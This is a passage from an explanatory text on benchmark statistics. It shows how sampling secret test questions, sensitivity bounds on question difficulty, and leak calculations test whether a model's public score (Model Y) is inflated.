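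The owner of a secret test can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of the questions and removing them from later rounds. A reviewer who finds 3 faulty questions in a random 100 can conclude from the Wilson interval that the faulty share of the whole test is probably below 9%. The sample must be random, since an owner who picks the questions will naturally pick good ones. Independent reviewers can also read the whole test under a confidentiality agreement, though readers then have to trust the reviewers. Publishing all the questions once the test is retired allows a full check, but only after people have used the scores.

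### Bounds on what nobody can measure

Systematic error rarely has a standard error, but an evaluator can calculate *sensitivity bounds* for it. To do this, the evaluator identifies the unknown quantity, chooses a range for it that the evidence supports, and recalculates the result across that range.

For Model Y, the main unknown is how much harder the fresh questions are. Call this d, the number of points by which a similar model that had seen neither set would score lower on the fresh one. The part of the gap that difficulty doesn't explain is 7.0 − d:

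| Fresh questions harder by (d) | Unexplained gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (slightly easier) | 8.0 | 2.3 to 13.7 |
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.3 to 12.7 |
| 1.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 to 11.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | −1.7 to 9.7 |

If d could be anywhere from −1 to 3, the unexplained gap is between 4 and 8 points before sampling error, and between −1.7 and 13.7 with it. If the fresh questions are harder by more than 1.3 points, the *tipping point*, the data are compatible with no inflation. The new ImageNet test set may have differed in difficulty from the original by several points despite great care to match it, so the evidence that Model Y's public score is inflated is only moderate. Testing a model that came out before the public questions would narrow the range for d, though that estimate would have its own sampling error.

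Bounds can also rule out an explanation. If 5% of the public questions leaked and the model answered all of those correctly, the correction from the earlier 1,000-question example gives an accuracy of 78.9% without the leak. A leak of that size could therefore explain only about 1 point of the gap. For the corrected accuracy to fall to 73%, about 26% of the questions, or 104 of the 400, would need to have leaked. If contamination checks found only a handful of recited questions, those alone can't explain a 7-point gap, though the checks may have missed others.

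Medical researchers face a similar problem when experts disagree about a diagnosis. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) checks whether its estimates of how well an AI system agrees with human readers change under other assumptions that experts could defend. A benchmark evaluator could do the same for disputed answer keys by grading once with each defensible key and reporting the lowest and highest scores.

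A sensitivity analysis is only as reliable as the range used in it. A developer who wants to keep the 80% figure can choose a narrow range for leaks, and a critic can choose a wide one. But both must state their range and justify it, so a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation with another value.
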